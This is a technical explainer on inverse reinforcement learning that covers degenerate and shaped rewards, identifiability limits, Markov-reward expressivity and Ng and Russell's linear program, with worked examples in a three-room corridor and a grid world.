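If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero from every state, so none is better than the expert's. Ng and Russell's inequalities cannot exclude this reward, because with $R = 0$ the left-hand side is zero for any transition matrices. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the solution degenerate because it also makes every other policy optimal and so has no practical use. In the corridor, for example, someone planning with this reward would have no reason to go right.

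*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses "degeneracy" more broadly in its abstract, to mean that a large set of rewards fits the same policy. Many of those rewards are as uninformative as zero, though this isn't always obvious.

### Constants

A reward of 5 in every room is just as empty. Every policy collects 5 at every step, which is worth 50 at a discount of 0.9. In the theorem, the inverse matrix turns a column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, into a column of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The rows of $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ are probabilities and each sum to one, so the rows of their difference sum to zero, and

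$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}\,\mathbf{1} = 0$$

Each row of the theorem's matrix therefore sums to zero, as in the corridor's first row, where −1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 0. So a constant reward always qualifies, and adding a constant to a feasible reward gives another feasible reward.

This depends on the process never ending. If the process ended when the agent reached room 3, with no reward afterwards, a reward of 1 per step in the other rooms would give the agent a reason to avoid room 3, and a reward of −1 would give it a reason to get there quickly.

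Writers often use the constant reward to show that IRL is ill-posed. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that this example is misleading, because it fails if the expert also values randomness in its choices. In the corridor, such an expert with a constant reward would go left and right equally often. The example is still valid in the classical formulation, where the expert is exactly optimal.

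### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family in 1999. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* they asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies as they are. Multiplying by a positive number is one such change, familiar from utility theory. Potential shaping is another. Take any function $\Phi$ of the states, called the potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add to the reward

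$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Over an infinite run everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's choices cannot affect. The value of every policy from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

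The theorem's converse also holds, so any other addition can make an agent choose a worse policy in some environment. Suppose a designer starts from the reward (0, 0, 1) and adds a bonus of 2 for each step from room 1 to room 2. Starting in room 1, going to room 3 is now worth 10.1, but alternating between rooms 1 and 2 is worth about 10.5, so the agent never reaches room 3. A potential of 0 in room 1 and 2.22 in the other two rooms also adds 2 for the step from room 1 to room 2, but it subtracts 2.22 for the step back, so the round trip adds nothing after discounting.

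Shaping can make a zero reward look meaningful. In the corridor, a potential of 10 in room 2 and 0 elsewhere turns a reward of zero into 9 for entering room 2 and −10 for leaving it. Room 2 now seems important, yet every policy is still optimal. Shaping can also hide that a reward depends only on room 3. With the expert's values (8.1, 9, 10) as the potential, (0, 0, 1) becomes 0 for going right in any room and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for going left in rooms 1, 2 and 3. These are the advantages from the earlier table.

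Shaping is more limited when rewards can depend only on the state. The added term depends on where the action leads, so all actions in a given state must lead to the same expected potential for the shaped reward to remain state-only. In the corridor, this requires all three rooms to have the same potential, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

The converse concerns changes that are safe in every environment. An observer in IRL has one known environment, where more changes are safe. Going from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.5, 1) is neither shaping nor rescaling, but "always go right" remains the only optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives the complete list for a fixed environment. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if some function $\Psi$ of the states satisfies

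$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s') \right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. $\Psi$ is the value function under the new reward. This is the explicit form again, except that every action that was not optimal must now have a strictly positive loss.

Rewards in that paper can also depend on the state the agent lands in, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose the action "right" succeeds four times in five and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Adding 1 to the reward for each success and subtracting 4 for each failure leaves the expected reward unchanged, so every policy keeps its value.

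### A reward for doing whatever the expert does

If rewards may depend on the action, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to every other action. The expert then receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible, and each deviation loses 1. In the explicit form, $V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state and the loss is 1 for every unchosen action.

A reward like this exists in every environment for any expert that picks one action per state, and it makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. But it only restates the policy as a table, with 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for every other action. In the corridor, it is the earlier reward of 0 for going right and −1 for going left, with 1 added to both. It contains no information about why the expert goes right, so if somebody rewires the controls, it transfers no better than a copied policy.

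This is not a problem for someone who only wants to imitate the expert. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) starts with this reward as a thought experiment, observing that a reinforcement learning agent trained on it would imitate the expert exactly. The method then uses recordings to estimate which state-action pairs belong to the expert's behaviour, and rewards the agent for staying among them. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a guarantee for a learner that is trained on a reward built from an expert's data and never has to find out what the expert wanted. The learner's distribution of states and actions comes close to the expert's, and so does the amount of reward it collects under any bounded reward function.

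That proof assumes an expert that picks one action per state. Every MDP has an optimal policy of that kind, so an agent never needs to randomise to be optimal under a fixed reward.

### What strict inequalities exclude

One repair is to require the expert's action to be strictly better than every alternative, with > in place of ≥. This excludes zero, constant rewards and every shaped version of zero, but not the reward for imitation, under which the expert's action is better than every alternative by 1 in every state.

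Requiring the expert's choice to be strictly better than every alternative rules out a reward of zero, but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. If (0, 0, 1) passes, so do (0, 0, 0.001) and (0, 0, 0.000001), because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the sign of the gap in value between the expert's choice and an alternative. There is therefore no smallest reward that meets the strict requirement.

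For an agent that computes exactly, a tiny multiple of a good reward is still a good reward, since only the unit has changed. But a planner that stops at a fixed numerical tolerance can miss a gap of a millionth. Fixing the scale of the reward solves this. Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1, and any strict solution can be rescaled to meet this requirement. Metelli and colleagues describe a version that keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 and requires a gap of at least some chosen $\beta$.

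### How much freedom is left?

When the expert picks one action per state, the explicit form lets the observer choose one free number for each state (the value) and one nonnegative number for each unchosen action in each state (the loss). With $S$ states and $A$ actions, that makes $S + S(A-1) = SA$ numbers, as many as there are unknown rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the feasible set has full dimension. In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, an observer who has seen the expert's choice in every state still has 80 numbers to choose, 60 of which must be nonnegative. If the observer sets all 60 losses to zero, the 20 values still generate a 20-dimensional family of rewards, and every policy is optimal under each of them.

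Counting dimensions understates how useful the observation is. Lazzati and Metelli also consider volume. They confine each state-action reward to the range from −1 to 1 and average over transition probabilities drawn uniformly at random. On average, every policy that picks one action per state is optimal for the same share of the rewards, which is about a trillionth with 20 states and 4 actions. The shares can be unequal in a particular environment. In one of their examples, which has two states, two actions and a discount close to 1, one of the four policies is optimal for a sixth of the volume instead of a quarter.

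With state-only rewards, the corridor has three unknowns, $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. Choosing a zero point and a unit fixes two of them. As long as room 3 is better than room 2, the observer can set $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$, and $R_1$ can then be anything up to 0.9. If somebody locked room 3, the value of $R_1$ would affect what the agent does. An agent with $R_1 = 0.5$ would settle in room 1, while an agent with $R_1 = -1$ would stay in room 2.

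### Three geometric cases

For some policies, no informative state-only reward exists. Komanduru and Honorio classify the possibilities geometrically, treating each row of the theorem's matrix as a point, with one point for each state and unchosen action. A reward satisfies the inequalities if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to that reward, or on the plane itself. They assume that no row is entirely zero, which would happen if another action led to the same next states with the same probabilities as the expert's.

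Which rewards qualify depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the origin is outside the hull, some rewards make the expert strictly optimal. If it is on the boundary, some nonzero rewards make the expert optimal, but each leaves a tie. Komanduru and Honorio write that if the origin is in the interior, no nonzero reward makes the expert's policy optimal.

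That last statement is wrong, because constant rewards always qualify. Each row sums to zero, so all the points lie in a hyperplane through the origin, and their hull has no interior in the full space. The classification works if interior and boundary are defined within that hyperplane. Then only constant rewards qualify when the origin is in the interior, and some non-constant reward also qualifies when it is on the boundary. The corridor has an example of each case, though the boundary case needs an extra action.

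| Position of the origin | What qualifies | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the hull | Some rewards make the expert strictly optimal | Always right | $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ |
| On the boundary | Non-constant rewards, always with a tie | Right in room 1, left in rooms 2 and 3, with "stay" available everywhere | $R_1 = R_2 \ge R_3$ |
| In the interior | Only constants | Right in room 1, left in room 2, right in room 3 | $R_1 = R_2 = R_3$ |

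The policy in the bottom row is optimal only if all three rooms have equal value. This is because going right in room 1 means room 2 is worth at least as much as room 1, going left in room 2 means room 1 is worth at least as much as room 3, and staying in room 3 means room 3 is worth at least as much as room 2. Of the eight policies that pick one action per room in the original corridor, six are strictly optimal for some state-only reward, and the other two are optimal only for constant rewards.

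In the boundary example, which rewards qualify depends on what else the agent could have done. Without "stay", an agent that goes right in room 1 and left in the other rooms might like room 2 best but be unable to stay there. The reward (1, 2, 0) makes that behaviour strictly optimal. If the agent can stay in room 2 and still doesn't, a preference for room 2 no longer explains why it moves back and forth between rooms 1 and 2.

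### An agent that alternates for ever

Lazzati and Metelli work through a smaller case of the same kind, with two rooms. The agent can stay or switch in each room, and the expert always switches. Switching is optimal in room 1 only if $V(2) \ge V(1)$, and in room 2 only if $V(1) \ge V(2)$. The values must therefore be equal, so $R_1 = R_2$. If one room had a higher reward, an optimal agent would go there and stay. At a discount of 0.9, the two rows of the theorem's matrix are about (−0.53, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.53). The origin is halfway between them, so only constant rewards qualify.

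A reward of 1 for switching rooms and 0 for staying explains the behaviour. Such a reward is plausible, since a guard on patrol or a swimmer doing lengths behaves in much the same way. But in this environment, a reward for moving is the same function as a reward for doing whatever the expert does, so the observer can't tell whether it has found the expert's aim or copied its policy. A third room would distinguish the two, because a reward for moving implies that the expert would leave that room, while a copied policy has no entry for it.

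Restricting the search to state-only rewards excludes the reward for imitation and much of the shaping, but it assumes that the agent's objective depends only on where it is. Enlarging the state can loosen this assumption. If the state records the previous room as well as the current one, a state-only reward can equal 1 whenever the two differ.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, which depends on the state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. A designer can usually convey a single policy by rewarding the agent for imitating it. Under their definition this can still fail, because no reward separates the policy from one that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discounts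 this type of counterexample because it requires a preference between two policies that lead to identical distributions of outcomes.

Sets of policies cause more serious failures. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. By the explicit form, if two policies are both optimal from every state, every action either one takes has zero loss, so a policy that follows one in some states and the other in the rest is also optimal. In the corridor, if "always right" and "always left" are both optimal, all six state-action pairs have zero loss, and going back and forth is just as good.

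Letting one acceptable policy be better than another doesn't help here, because each would still have to beat every policy that differs from it in a single state, and any policy that does so is optimal. It does help with some other tasks. In a world with two states and two actions, Abel and colleagues found a reward that ranks three of the four policies above the fourth, although no reward makes exactly those three optimal.

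They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It solves a linear program that compares the discounted visits of the acceptable policies with those of policies that differ from them by one action. This is similar to Ng and Russell's construction, but a designer runs it before there is any behaviour to observe. In experiments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

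A richer state can sometimes help, as it did for the alternating agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample this way in 2022. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

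An observer who uses IRL gets no warning that the expert has a goal of this sort. Suppose an agent in the corridor wants to keep going in one direction, doesn't mind which, and happens to go right. It behaves the same as an agent with the reward (0, 0, 1). That reward satisfies the inequalities, but neither it nor any other reward that satisfies them expresses the agent's goal.

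## How did Ng and Russell choose one reward from the set?

Ng and Russell look for a reward under which departing from the expert's policy loses as much expected reward as possible, and they prefer small rewards to large ones. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls such criteria "natural heuristics". They don't follow from the theorem, which gives no basis for preferring one reward in the feasible set to another. They are practical because they turn the choice into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

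### Making deviations costly

The margin in a state is the amount by which the expert's action beats the next best one. Ng and Russell add up the margins of all states and maximise the total:

$$\sum_s \left[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $Q$ is the action value under the expert's policy, so each term is the smallest loss from deviating once in that state. Zero and constant rewards have a total margin of zero, so maximising the total excludes them if any reward in the set has a positive total.

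In the corridor, the reward (0, 0, 1) has margins of 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9, which add up to 3.42. The total for (0, 0.5, 1) is 2.61, so (0, 0, 1) ranks higher. The Gradient gives the intuition that a good reward should clearly distinguish the expert's policy from others. A clear distinction makes the reward more useful for reproducing the behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what the expert wants. For example, a driver may prefer the middle lane only slightly, and a rule that maximises margins will exaggerate that preference.

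Ng and Russell's objective counts only the expert's advantage over the next-best action. Some later accounts, such as *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) and Parr's *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), add up the expert's advantage over every other action. The two objectives are the same when there are only two actions, but they can differ a good deal when there are more. For example, if one alternative is to drive off a cliff, the sum keeps growing as the reward at the bottom of the cliff gets worse, even though it was already clear that the driver preferred the road.

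### Why the rewards need a bound and a penalty

Doubling a reward doubles all its margins, so without a limit their total could grow forever. Ng and Russell therefore require every reward to lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Both bounds are necessary. Parr's slides state only the upper bound, which would let the total in the corridor grow forever as the reward in room 1 became more negative.

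The value of $R_{\max}$ hardly matters, because changing it from 1 to 100 multiplies the chosen reward by 100 and leaves the expert's preferences the same. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) therefore tell users to choose any positive value.

Finally, Ng and Russell subtract an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, where $\lambda$ is a nonnegative number the observer chooses. They regard a reward with small entries as simpler, and Mario Martin, in lecture slides on the method, calls small rewards "more natural". The Gradient compares the penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, where a similar term discourages needlessly complicated models.

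An L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the objective for each unit of reward, whatever the state. Unless an optimality condition requires otherwise, a state's reward is nonzero only if each unit raises the total margin by more than $\lambda$. A squared penalty would subtract almost nothing for the first small amount of reward, so most states would have a small nonzero reward.

The bound is still necessary with the penalty, because doubling a reward doubles both the margin and the penalty. If the margin exceeds the penalty for some reward, scaling up that reward increases the difference without limit.

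### The linear program

With $N$ states and $k$ actions, the whole problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left\{ \bigl(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\bigr)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right\} - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |R_i|$$

over rewards that satisfy the theorem's inequalities and the bound. $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of the matrix $P_a$. This form, which Arthur Fischer also gives in a paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt, leaves out the factor $\gamma$ that multiplies every margin. That changes only the unit in which we measure $\lambda$.

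The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, so a linear program can't contain them directly. The standard remedy is to give each state two auxiliary variables, $t_i$ for the minimum and $u_i$ for the absolute value. Write $m_{i,a}$ for the row of numbers $\bigl(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\bigr)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$, which the observer can calculate in advance. The program is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
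\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_i t_i - \lambda \sum_i u_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & m_{i,a} R \ge t_i && \text{for every state } i \text{ and every } a \ne a_1 \\
& m_{i,a} R \ge 0 && \text{for every state } i \text{ and every } a \ne a_1 \\
& -u_i \le R_i \le u_i && \text{for every state } i \\
& -R_{\max} \le R_i \le R_{\max} && \text{for every state } i
\end{aligned}
$$

At the solution, $t_i$ equals the smallest of the state's margins, because it can't exceed any of them and maximising pushes it up to that limit. The variable $u_i$ equals $|R_i|$, because the penalty pushes it down to that value.

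There are $3N$ variables and $2N(k+1)$ inequalities, or 60 variables and 200 inequalities for 20 states and 4 actions. Zhu and colleagues count $2Nk$ inequalities because they leave the absolute values to CVXPY, a Python package. They also observe that explicitly requiring the auxiliary variables to be nonnegative ($t_i \ge 0$ in the notation above) doesn't change the solution. This makes the second line of constraints redundant, because if the smallest margin is nonnegative, all of them are.

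### The corridor, solved by hand

In the corridor each room has only one alternative action, so the minimum disappears and the total margin is the sum of the three rows of the theorem's matrix. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the objective is

$$-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3 - \lambda\bigl(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|\bigr)$$

If we ignore the optimality conditions, we can choose each reward separately. Lowering $R_1$ from 0 to −1 adds 2 to the margin and increases the penalty by $\lambda$, so it improves the objective when $\lambda$ is below 2. Lowering $R_2$ improves the objective when $\lambda$ is below 1.8, and raising $R_3$ improves it when $\lambda$ is below 3.8. The resulting rewards all satisfy $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$, so they also solve the full problem.

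| $\lambda$ | Chosen reward | Total margin | Sum of absolute rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 7.6 | 3 |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5.8 | 2 |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.8 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ rises, room 3 keeps the maximum reward of 1 until $\lambda$ reaches 3.8, when the whole reward drops to zero at once rather than fading. Ng and Russell describe this collapse in general. In Fischer's account, the chosen reward is zero when $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$ and stays at least a fixed distance from zero when $\lambda$ is below it.

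The collapse happens because both parts of the objective grow in proportion to the reward. If some reward in the feasible set has a positive score, enlarging it improves the score until one of its entries reaches $R_{\max}$. The best reward therefore always touches the bound, unless no reward has a positive score, in which case zero is best. The threshold is the largest margin available per unit of absolute reward:

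$$\lambda_0 = \max_{R \ne 0} \; \frac{\text{total margin of } R}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

where $R$ ranges over the feasible set. For the three nonzero rewards in the table this ratio is 2.53, 2.9 and 3.8.

### Setting the penalty just below the threshold

Ng and Russell suggest a value of $\lambda$ just below $\lambda_0$ because it gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. In the corridor, this reward is (0, 0, 1), which seems a sensible description of an agent that walks to room 3 and stays there.

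Finding $\lambda_0$ takes some work in a larger problem. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula from the slopes of the total margin at $R = 0$. When the margin is linear, the formula reduces to the margin's largest coefficient in absolute value, which is 3.8 in the corridor. Their proof doesn't use the optimality conditions, which remove candidates and can only lower $\lambda_0$, so in general the formula gives an upper limit.

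Ng and Russell recommend finding the threshold by bisection. The user starts with an interval that contains the threshold, solves the program at the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the solution is nonzero or the lower half if it is zero. Starting from 0 and 10 in the corridor, the midpoints are 5 (zero), 2.5 (nonzero), 3.75 (nonzero) and 4.375 (zero), so after four solutions the threshold lies between 3.75 and 4.375. Their code for this search also requires all rewards to be nonnegative, which their main program does not.

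The threshold also depends on which actions the observer lists. Suppose we give the corridor a third action, "stay", which leaves the agent where it is. The feasible set doesn't change. But in room 3 "stay" does the same thing as "right", so the margin there is zero, and in room 2 the next best action is now to stay instead of going back. The total margin becomes $-R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3$, half of what it was, and the threshold falls to 1.9. An observer using $\lambda = 3$ would get (0, 0, 1) without the extra action and the zero reward with it, although the expert behaves the same way either way. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one environment therefore may not work in another.

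### The 5×5 grid

Ng and Russell first tried the program on a grid of 25 squares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation by Shaz-5, restates the set-up. The agent starts in the lower-left square and has to reach the upper-right one, an absorbing state that it never leaves. The four actions are the compass directions, and each has a 30 per cent chance of moving the agent in a random direction instead. The true reward is 1 in the upper-right square and 0 everywhere else. The program receives the optimal policy and the transition probabilities, and is tested on whether it recovers that reward.

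For this grid the linear program has 75 variables and 250 inequalities. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a grid with the same settings and specifies that, 30 per cent of the time, the environment carries out an action drawn at random from all four. The intended action therefore happens 77.5 per cent of the time. Since the random part is the same whatever the agent chooses, it cancels in the inequalities' $P_{a_1} - P_a$ term, which is 70 per cent of its noise-free value.

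With a small penalty, the recovered reward is relatively complicated. As $\lambda$ increases, it becomes simpler and so more like the true reward, which is about as simple as a nonzero reward can be. The Gradient reproduces plots from the paper that illustrate this. Shaz-5 also reports a recovered reward that closely approximates the true one.

This test is favourable because the true reward has a single nonzero entry, which is the kind of reward an L1 penalty selects. Success here shows that the program works when the expert's reward matches the designer's idea of simplicity, but it is little evidence that the program works for experts with more varied rewards.

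The grid is also symmetric about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so under the true reward "up" and "right" are equally good in the four squares on that diagonal before the goal. A policy that picks one action per square must still choose one of them. The true reward has no margin in those squares, but a reward that slightly favours the expert's side of the diagonal has a positive one. Maximising the margin can therefore select a reward that favours one side only because the expert's policy had to break a tie.

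Zhu and colleagues ran the same method on a larger, 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. With $\lambda = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 100$, they solved the program in 1.65 seconds. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.85, and their optimal policies gave the same action in 94 per cent of the squares.

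The 94 per cent seems too low, because the program's constraints make the expert's policy optimal in every square, so a planner using the recovered reward should be able to match it completely. The remaining 6 per cent, about 15 squares, presumably come from ties, where the planner picked a different but equally good action, or from numerical error. In either case, the recovered reward gave the expert's action no appreciable margin in those squares.

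### A large total can hide a missing margin

It is easy to construct a tie of this kind. Take a different expert in the original corridor, who goes left in room 1 and right in rooms 2 and 3. It stays at whichever end it finds itself, and from the middle it heads for room 3. Its margins, again without the factor $\gamma$, are

| Room | Expert's action | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | $10R_1 - R_2 - 9R_3$ |
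| 2 | Right | $10R_3 - 10R_1$ |
| 3 | Right | $R_3 - R_2$ |

The total is $2R_3 - 2R_2$, which doesn't depend on $R_1$. A higher reward in room 1 makes staying there more attractive and going right from room 2 less attractive by the same amount. Without a penalty, the program sets $R_2 = -1$ and $R_3 = 1$, but every value of $R_1$ from 0.8 to 1 is equally good, so two correct solvers could return different rewards.

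One of the main arguments for the method is reproducibility. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for neuroscience and psychology, where researchers build later analyses on the estimated reward and need to be able to reproduce it. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum, as it can with many later methods. But convexity does not guarantee a unique optimum, so two solvers could still return different rewards.

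Adding a small penalty selects (0.8, −1, 1), since 0.8 is the smallest allowed value of $R_1$. At that value the margin in room 1 is zero, so an agent with this reward would do equally well by leaving room 1 and walking to room 3, which the expert never does. The total margin is 4, the maximum possible, but all of it comes from the other two rooms.

Following Ng and Russell's advice doesn't help here. The threshold for this expert is 2, and just below it the program returns (0, −1, 0.11), which again leaves a tie in room 1. A simpler reward, (0, −1, 0), also makes the expert optimal and has the same margin per unit of absolute reward. The program returns the first because its total absolute reward is slightly larger, and below the threshold, when two rewards have the same margin per unit, the larger one scores higher.

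Requiring the expert's action to beat each alternative by a set margin in every state avoids these ties whenever a strict solution exists. Komanduru and Honorio require a margin of at least 1. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a softer version, which also uses a margin of 1 but penalizes shortfalls instead of ruling them out. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, also sets the margins in advance and looks for small weights that achieve them.

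### Which room comes second?

For the expert who always goes right, the feasible set leaves open whether room 1 or room 2 is better. The program's solution depends on $\lambda$, but less than the table of solutions suggests. Doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 gives (−1, −1, 1), so the solution without a penalty and the solution just below the threshold describe the same preferences, with rooms 1 and 2 equally good. The program ranks room 2 above room 1 only when $\lambda$ is between 1.8 and 2, where it returns (−1, 0, 1).

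If the expert's true reward is (0, 0.5, 1), the program doesn't return it at any $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ in the narrow range from 1.8 to 2, it returns (−1, 0, 1), which is equivalent because it equals the true reward doubled, minus 1. This match is luck, because an expert with the reward (0.5, 0, 1) behaves identically. The program therefore gets the same input and gives the same output for that expert, and no $\lambda$ produces the right reward or an equivalent one.

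The order of the two rooms in that range comes from the decision to count every state equally. If we instead weight each margin by the discounted visits of an expert who starts in room 1, which are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, the total becomes

$$-1.9R_1 - 8.81R_2 + 10.71R_3$$

The program now returns (−1, −1, 1) for $\lambda$ up to 1.9, then (0, −1, 1) up to 8.81, and then (0, 0, 1) up to 10.71. The second solution is equivalent to (0.5, 0, 1), the reward that equal weights could never produce, and it gives room 1 a higher reward than room 2.

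Neither weighting is obviously correct. Equal weights give a state the expert almost never enters as much influence as one where it spends most of its time. Weighting by visits gives more influence to the states the expert visits most, but it makes the answer depend on where the expert started. In both cases, which room comes second depends on the weights, not on the expert's behaviour.

### The choice of unknowns

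The L1 penalty measures distance from zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the penalty even though it makes no difference to behaviour. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0) have the same margins, but the second has twice the penalty. The penalty therefore favours explanations with one good room over explanations with two bad ones. If the observer requires all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, a variant that Zhu and colleagues allow for, then even without a penalty the program returns (0, 0, 1) for the expert who always goes right.

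A more serious dependence appears when rewards can depend on the action. The corridor then has six unknowns, and the margin in each room includes the difference between the immediate rewards for going right and going left. Adding up the margins, this time with the factor $\gamma$, gives

$$-0.8\,r(1,\text{right}) - 0.62\,r(2,\text{right}) + 4.42\,r(3,\text{right}) - r(1,\text{left}) - r(2,\text{left}) - r(3,\text{left})$$

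For $\lambda$ between 1 and 4.42, the program sets $r(3,\text{right})$ to 1 and every other reward to 0. This suggests that the expert likes pressing "right" in room 3, rather than just being there, as the state-only rewards suggested. An agent that pressed "left" in room 3 would get no reward for that step. Ng and Russell's criteria are the same in both cases, and the conclusions differ only because the program now solves for a reward for each action in each state instead of one reward per state.

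According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell expected other useful heuristics to exist besides their own criteria, and later researchers have proposed many. Skanda Vaidyanath writes in a review of the paper that they hoped to find rewards that were both simple and "easy to learn" from. These two aims can conflict. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no feedback from (0, 0, 1) until it happens to reach room 3. The shaped version, which gives 0 for going right and a negative reward for going left in each room, provides feedback at every step, but it has three nonzero entries instead of one.

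## What if there are too many states, or only recorded trajectories?

The linear program for a finite MDP has three variables for every state. If a state consists of four measurements and each can take 100 values, there are 100 million states and 300 million variables. If the measurements are continuous, a table can't list a reward for every state. The program also needs the expert's action in every state, which a recording of a driver or a bee doesn't contain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore adds two algorithms. One handles large or infinite state spaces but still assumes a known policy, and the other works from recorded trajectories.

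### Rewards built from features

To reduce the number of unknowns, Ng and Russell consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

A feature $\phi_i$ is a number the observer can calculate from the state. The Gradient gives the example of a car's average speed, which can replace a record of the car's position at every moment. The observer chooses the features in advance, so only the $d$ weights are unknown.

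The values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, so they are linear in the weights too. Let $V_i$ be the value function that the expert's policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the whole reward. Then

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, V_i(s)$$

The observer can calculate or estimate each $V_i$ without knowing the weights. The expert's action $a_1$ is at least as good as another action $a$ in state $s$ if

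$$x_{s,a} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \left( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a_1)}[V_i(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V_i(s')] \right) \ge 0$$

which is a linear inequality in $d$ unknowns, however many states there are.

Besides saving computation, the choice of features affects which reward is recovered. In the corridor, suppose the only feature is the room number and its weight must lie between −1 and 1. For the expert who always goes right, maximising the total margin gives a weight of 1 and the reward (1, 2, 3). This reward ranks room 2 above room 1 because of the feature the observer chose, since the expert's behaviour doesn't support either order.

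### Sampled states and a doubled penalty

An infinite state space still has infinitely many inequalities, at least one for each state. Ng and Russell check them only in a large finite sample of states, $S_0$. They also stop insisting that every inequality hold, because the features may be too crude for any useful reward to make the expert exactly optimal. The program is to maximise

$$\sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \ne a_1} p(x_{s,a}) \quad \text{subject to } -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1, \qquad p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

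The function $p(x)$ counts a positive margin once and a violation double, so it equals the smaller of $x$ and $2x$. A linear program can therefore represent it with one auxiliary variable per sampled state, constrained to be at most $x_{s,a}$ and at most $2x_{s,a}$ for every action $a$. If violations counted half instead of double, $p(x)$ would be the larger of $x$ and $x/2$, and this formulation would not work.

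Requiring exact optimality can be too strict. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is whether a room is at an end, (1, 0, 1). An expert who always goes right leaves one end room for the other, and the only weight that makes this optimal is zero. The softer program returns a weight of 1. The margins are −0.1, 0.9 and 1 in rooms 1, 2 and 3, and the negative margin counts double, so the score is −0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7. This reward makes it optimal to stay in room 3 but not to leave room 1.

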